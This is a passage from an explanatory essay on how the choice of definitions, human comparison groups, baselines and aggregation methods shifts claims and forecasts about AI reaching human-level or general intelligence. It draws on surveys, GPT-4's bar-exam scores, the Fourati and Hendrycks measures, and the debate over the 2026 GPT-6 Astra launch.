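| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | most of the institute's panel agree that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | the same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
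| AI researchers, 2023 | machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 2116 |

The dates of 2047 and 2050 would be later if they didn't assume that the panel will agree before 2100. The median expert puts the chance of such agreement at 80 per cent. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore 40 per cent (half of 80), and the experts' figures imply 60 per cent by 2065. If the chance rises steadily between those years, it reaches 50 per cent in about 2057. This calculation is rough, because it combines medians from different answers.

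The two Metaculus dates are about four years apart. Most of that gap probably comes from the definitions, since both forecasts were made by users of the same site at the same time. The two dates from AI researchers are 69 years apart, although both questions compare machines with the same human workers. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The wording seems to have affected the researchers' answers more than any choice of human level did.

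Forecasts still differ when the definition is held fixed. Henshall reports that AI researchers' median date for machines doing every task was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 a year later. In the 2023 survey, 10 per cent of researchers gave even odds of this happening by 2030, while 18 per cent thought it wouldn't happen until after 2100. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes a 2022 survey in which superforecasters, using Metaculus's definition, gave only a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2048. They answered before ChatGPT appeared, which explains some of the gap between their forecasts and those of today's Metaculus users.

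So the definition can shift a forecast by anything from a few years to several decades, but people who use the same definition can disagree by just as much. Comparing two forecasts is most useful when the same person made both with the same definition. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* notes that some forecasters have used different definitions at different times, so even one person's forecasts may not be comparable.

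### One exam score, four percentiles

The choice of human comparison group can also change how a machine ranks after it has taken a test. OpenAI had put GPT-4's bar examination score in the top tenth, and Eric Martínez's re-analysis compared that score with those of several groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates, many of whom had failed before | about 90th percentile | not estimated |
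| July candidates | about 68th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

Each of these groups is a useful comparison for some purpose. Someone who wants to know whether GPT-4 could pass the bar exam can compare it with first-time candidates. A client choosing between GPT-4 and a newly qualified lawyer needs the last row, and probably the essay column, because writing is closer to a lawyer's work than answering multiple-choice questions.

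Whether GPT-4 passed the bar exam doesn't depend on which group of people it is compared with, because the pass mark is the same whoever else sits the exam. Its reported score was above the mark in every state that used the exam. That score depends on the marking, however, and Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result but questioned how the essays had been graded.

### Recruiting a human baseline

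Researchers have often recruited people for human baselines casually. In 2025 Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 published baselines and concluded that current methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between people and machines reliably. They published a checklist for reporting who took part and under what conditions.

A human baseline can be unreliable because it tests too few people. Suppose individual scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of five people can miss the true average by nine points, while the average of 500 will usually be within one. A machine that beats a five-person baseline by five points may therefore still be below the average person. Finding the best human level takes far more people, because a small sample is unlikely to include anyone exceptional.

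*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the machine. According to the census figures, the education requirement excludes about 9 per cent of American adults over 25. Excluding them makes sense for tasks that assume schooling, but it raises the bottom of the human range, so a machine would seem to enter that range later than if they were included.

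ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public on ARC-AGI-3 before it released the games. It didn't select them for skill at puzzles, and paid them $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed. But its baseline for each level counts only the people who finished that level. If ten people try a level and four finish, the median finisher has done better than eight of the ten, so "human parity" on such a level means matching a fairly strong player.

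Even researchers who use the same people and models can reach opposite conclusions if they set the task differently. One team found that three language models were close to guessing when asked whether sentences were grammatical, and often changed their answers. Hu and colleagues re-evaluated the models, found that they agreed with people on the main constructions, and argued that direct questions were a poor way to test a model's grammar. In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) answered that the re-evaluation held people and models to different standards and so overestimated the models.

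### Five abilities, three dates

Even with a single human level and a perfect baseline, a machine with uneven abilities would not reach parity on one date. Suppose researchers test a machine every year on five abilities and give its percentile on each within a representative sample of adults. These percentiles are invented.

| Ability | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
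| Recalling facts | 55 | 75 | 90 | 97 | 99 |
| Writing | 30 | 50 | 70 | 85 | 93 |
| Mathematics | 20 | 45 | 75 | 92 | 98 |
| Planning a long project | 4 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 65 |
| Learning on the job | 1 | 3 | 8 | 22 | 52 |
| Average | 22 | 37 | 53 | 67 | 81 |

If the human level is the 50th percentile, the machine reaches parity in year 0 by its best ability, in year 2 by its average ability and in year 4 by its worst. Observers who agree on every score could therefore announce parity up to four years apart if they use different measures.

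The dates also depend on which abilities are listed. If the researchers add handling objects, and the machine stays at the 1st percentile there, the average doesn't pass 50 until year 3, and the table no longer has a date for the worst ability.

Judging a machine by its worst ability is much stricter than asking it to match an average person, because people's abilities are uneven too. If the five abilities were unrelated, only one person in 32 would be above the median in all of them. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, which is plausible for mental tests, the share is one in six. A sceptic who waits until year 4 to recognise parity is then using a standard that five-sixths of people fail. By that year the machine also outperforms at least 93 per cent of people in three of the five abilities.

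Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, shows the same effect with real models. He argues that a strength in one ability shouldn't make up for a total lack of another, as it does in the simple average that Hendrycks and colleagues use. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Fourati combines the ten scores with a family of averages that penalise weak spots more and more heavily:

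M = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and lower values of p give the weakest abilities more weight. By Fourati's figures, GPT-5 scores 58 per cent at p = 1, 16 per cent as p approaches 0 (the geometric mean) and almost zero at p = −1. His own measure averages the results between p = −1 and p = 1, and puts GPT-5 at 24 per cent.

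The 16 per cent depends heavily on how Fourati treats a score of zero. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single zero should make the whole result zero. To avoid this, he replaces zero with one millionth. If he had used 1 per cent instead, GPT-5 would have scored about 39 per cent. He is right that an average can hide a serious gap, but how serious the gap is depends on what someone wants the machine to do, and no formula can settle that.

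### Announcements that parity has arrived

In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, argued in the magazine *Noema* that AGI was already here. They emphasised the breadth of the leading language models, which could discuss almost any topic, perform many kinds of task, work in many languages and follow new instructions. They admitted that the models had many flaws, but expected people decades later to recognise them as the first true examples of AGI, just as people now recognise the ENIAC of 1945 as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

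A month later, Morris and colleagues placed the same generation of models at "Emerging AGI", a level below "Competent" that roughly corresponds to an unskilled person. The two judgements are compatible, because Agüera y Arcas and Norvig asked whether the models were general, while Morris and colleagues also asked how good they were.

In a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) went further. They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and take individual people as the standard. In their university's account of the comment, Erika Johnson describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation and literacy, the next includes olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific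 discovery. Chen and colleagues think language models have reached the first two. They don't require the third, because hardly anyone reaches it.

They answer most objections by asking whether a person would have to meet the same demand. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, so they see no reason to require a capable body. A chess master who took ten years to learn is no worse than an equally strong player who took one, so they don't count slow learning against the machine. This is a sensible check on double standards, but the chess example assumes that intelligence is competence and not learning rate. Someone who thinks intelligence is mainly the ability to learn, as Chollet does, would regard the difference in learning time as the most important fact about the two players.

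In a discussion of the comment at Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Daniel Story points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, yet call it "anthropocentric bias" to require the motor control that some human tasks need. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". This matters because many animals arguably have a general intelligence that is far from human-level.

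Tim Maudlin raises a deeper objection in the same discussion. An enormous table that listed a good reply to every possible message would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. He concludes that behaviour alone can't define intelligence, and that the same behaviour, such as passing an exam, is better evidence of intelligence in a person than in a machine. But he also says that no output could ever be enough by itself to establish intelligence, and anyone who accepts that will not recognise parity from test results, however good.

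Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of what they do, whereas we can already explain what language models do as statistical prediction of text. But people would still be intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained the brain. Leon Bergen, one of the comment's four authors, also disputes the premise that we can explain language models. He told Johnson that researchers built them without understanding why they succeeded. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the whole claim to functionalism, a theory of mind that has influenced AI since Turing. If he is right, readers who reject functionalism have no reason to accept the conclusion.

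Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give testable reasons for their view in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They say AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, which high scores on fixed tests don't show. In one experiment they cite, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The two groups' final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement and the models answered confidently. That is a real difference in ability, because rating sources well includes knowing when to withhold judgement.

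Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, and reports that few firms earn much from it. But firms may adopt capable AI slowly because of cost, law or habit, and this evidence dates from 2025 or earlier.

The dispute started again in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and, in TNW's words, "declared the AGI era" based on the model's near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation calling the model "a meaningful step change", but the foundation's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra had learned to play closed games with fixed rules, which is a small part of that. Marcus also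 disputed that Astra was AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper *Expansión*.

Astra's standing on broader tests changed within days. TNW reports that at launch it scored 61 on an index by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, no higher than the model it replaced and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The firm then revised its mix of tasks, and in its table of 7 September Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first. Neither ranking compares Astra with people, but the change shows how much a rating of general ability can depend on which tasks are included.

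Astra would also have failed the cost condition in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, if applied to these games. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, and Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817. Astra's cost per game would be within five times the human cost only if the hidden set contained nearly 300 games, and it is much smaller than that.

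### Why people may not notice parity

Parity on a wide set of abilities is likely to arrive over a period rather than at a single moment. In the invented example, that period runs from year 0 to year 4, and real models have already reached different human levels years apart on different kinds of task. During such a period, "machines have reached the human level" and "machines are still below it" can both be true of the same machine, and more testing won't make either false.

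*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's term "strict AGI", which means a system that behaves like a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. A machine could also become far more capable than people overall without passing through this stage, because its weaknesses could last until its strengths were superhuman. Observers waiting for a machine that seems like a person would then see no point at which to announce parity.

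People may agree only after the fact that parity has arrived, and some forecasts are explicitly about such agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is predicting when more than half of its members will say that AGI exists. Henshall describes a 2022 tournament that asked superforecasters when Bostrom would affirm that it does. Such questions have clear answers, but a late date could mean that the forecaster expects either slow progress or stubborn judges. Readers can easily miss the distinction. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected an earlier report because a survey question had asked people to predict what others would conclude.

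If observers raise the standard as the machine improves, they can miss parity when it arrives. Suppose they judge the five-ability machine by its average, and require the 50th percentile in year 0, the 60th in year 1, and ten points more each year after that. The machine's averages in years 0 to 4 are 22, 37, 53, 67 and 81, so it falls short every year, although it passed the original standard in year 2. A human standard can't rise above the best human, but observers who keep raising it that far will recognise parity only when the machine reaches the top of the human range.

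The standard can rise without anyone deciding to raise it, because professionals increasingly use AI in their work. A baseline measured from professionals in 2030 would include the AI's help. A person who uses AI well should do at least as well as the AI alone, so AI could never overtake this baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute guards against this problem by comparing AI with professionals' performance in 2025. Samotsvety's definition has a similar problem, because its human can consult experts and the definition doesn't cover what happens when those experts consult an AI.

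### Fixing the criteria in advance

One remedy is to write down the criteria before machines can meet them. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that the criteria for AGI keep shifting, and their score is an attempt to stop this. Marcus is one of the paper's 33 authors, so he has put his name to a definition under which a machine scoring 100 per cent would be AGI. If he later denied that such a machine was AGI, readers could fairly ask him why.

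A fixed criterion can still turn out to be a bad one, giving a precise date for an event that no longer matters much. 80,000 Hours thinks Metaculus's stricter question is too demanding because it requires robotics, and so could miss a system that does most office work and scientific research. It also thinks the question is too lenient, since a system could satisfy it without being able to complete long independent projects, and so still be unable to do most remote jobs. The weaker question depends on the style of a contest that last ran in 2019.

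Fixing the questions creates another problem, because models can learn them. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore specify kinds of task and let anyone test a machine with the best materials available. This protects the definition from leaked answers, but two honest assessors may give the same machine different scores. Publishing the test materials and settings before the result would help. TNW cites a report in *Fortune* that OpenAI altered five published figures after Astra's launch. The figure for Astra's hallucination rate, for example, went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few points, but that much variation can decide whether a machine has reached a threshold.

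Someone also has to decide whether the machine has met the criterion. Aguilera Briones proposes asking of any definition who wrote it, who gains from it, who certifies the result, who can check it from outside and who may revise it. Aguilera Briones applied this method to a claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks, and found that the claim held only under definitions based on performance. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone and says that others need to repeat it. The questions are useful even without the scores, because a company that sells a model has an interest in the answer. When OpenAI and Microsoft revised their partnership in October 2025, they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

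### Thresholds for particular abilities

Many decisions don't depend on when AI reaches general parity. An employer who wants to automate routine letters needs to know how well the machine writes. A regulator deciding whether a machine may run a long project unsupervised needs to know how well it plans and learns from mistakes. In the invented example, the machine reaches these thresholds years apart, so the average, which passes 50 in year 2, would mislead both.

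Some companies' safety policies already work this way. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, treats a model as high-risk in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The company can apply this rule without deciding whether the model is generally intelligent. The threshold doesn't require parity with experts, since a model can help a novice while knowing much less than an expert.

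Narrow thresholds are easier to test and harder to explain away, but they cover only the abilities someone thought to include. Astra's result on the same games depended heavily on the software around it, so whoever sets a threshold also has to specify whether it applies to the model alone or to the strongest system people can build from it.

Testing each ability separately can also miss what a machine and a person can do together. In year 3, the invented machine still plans long projects worse than the average adult. But a competent manager could do the planning and leave the writing and mathematics to the machine. Together they might replace a whole office a year before the machine reached parity in planning.
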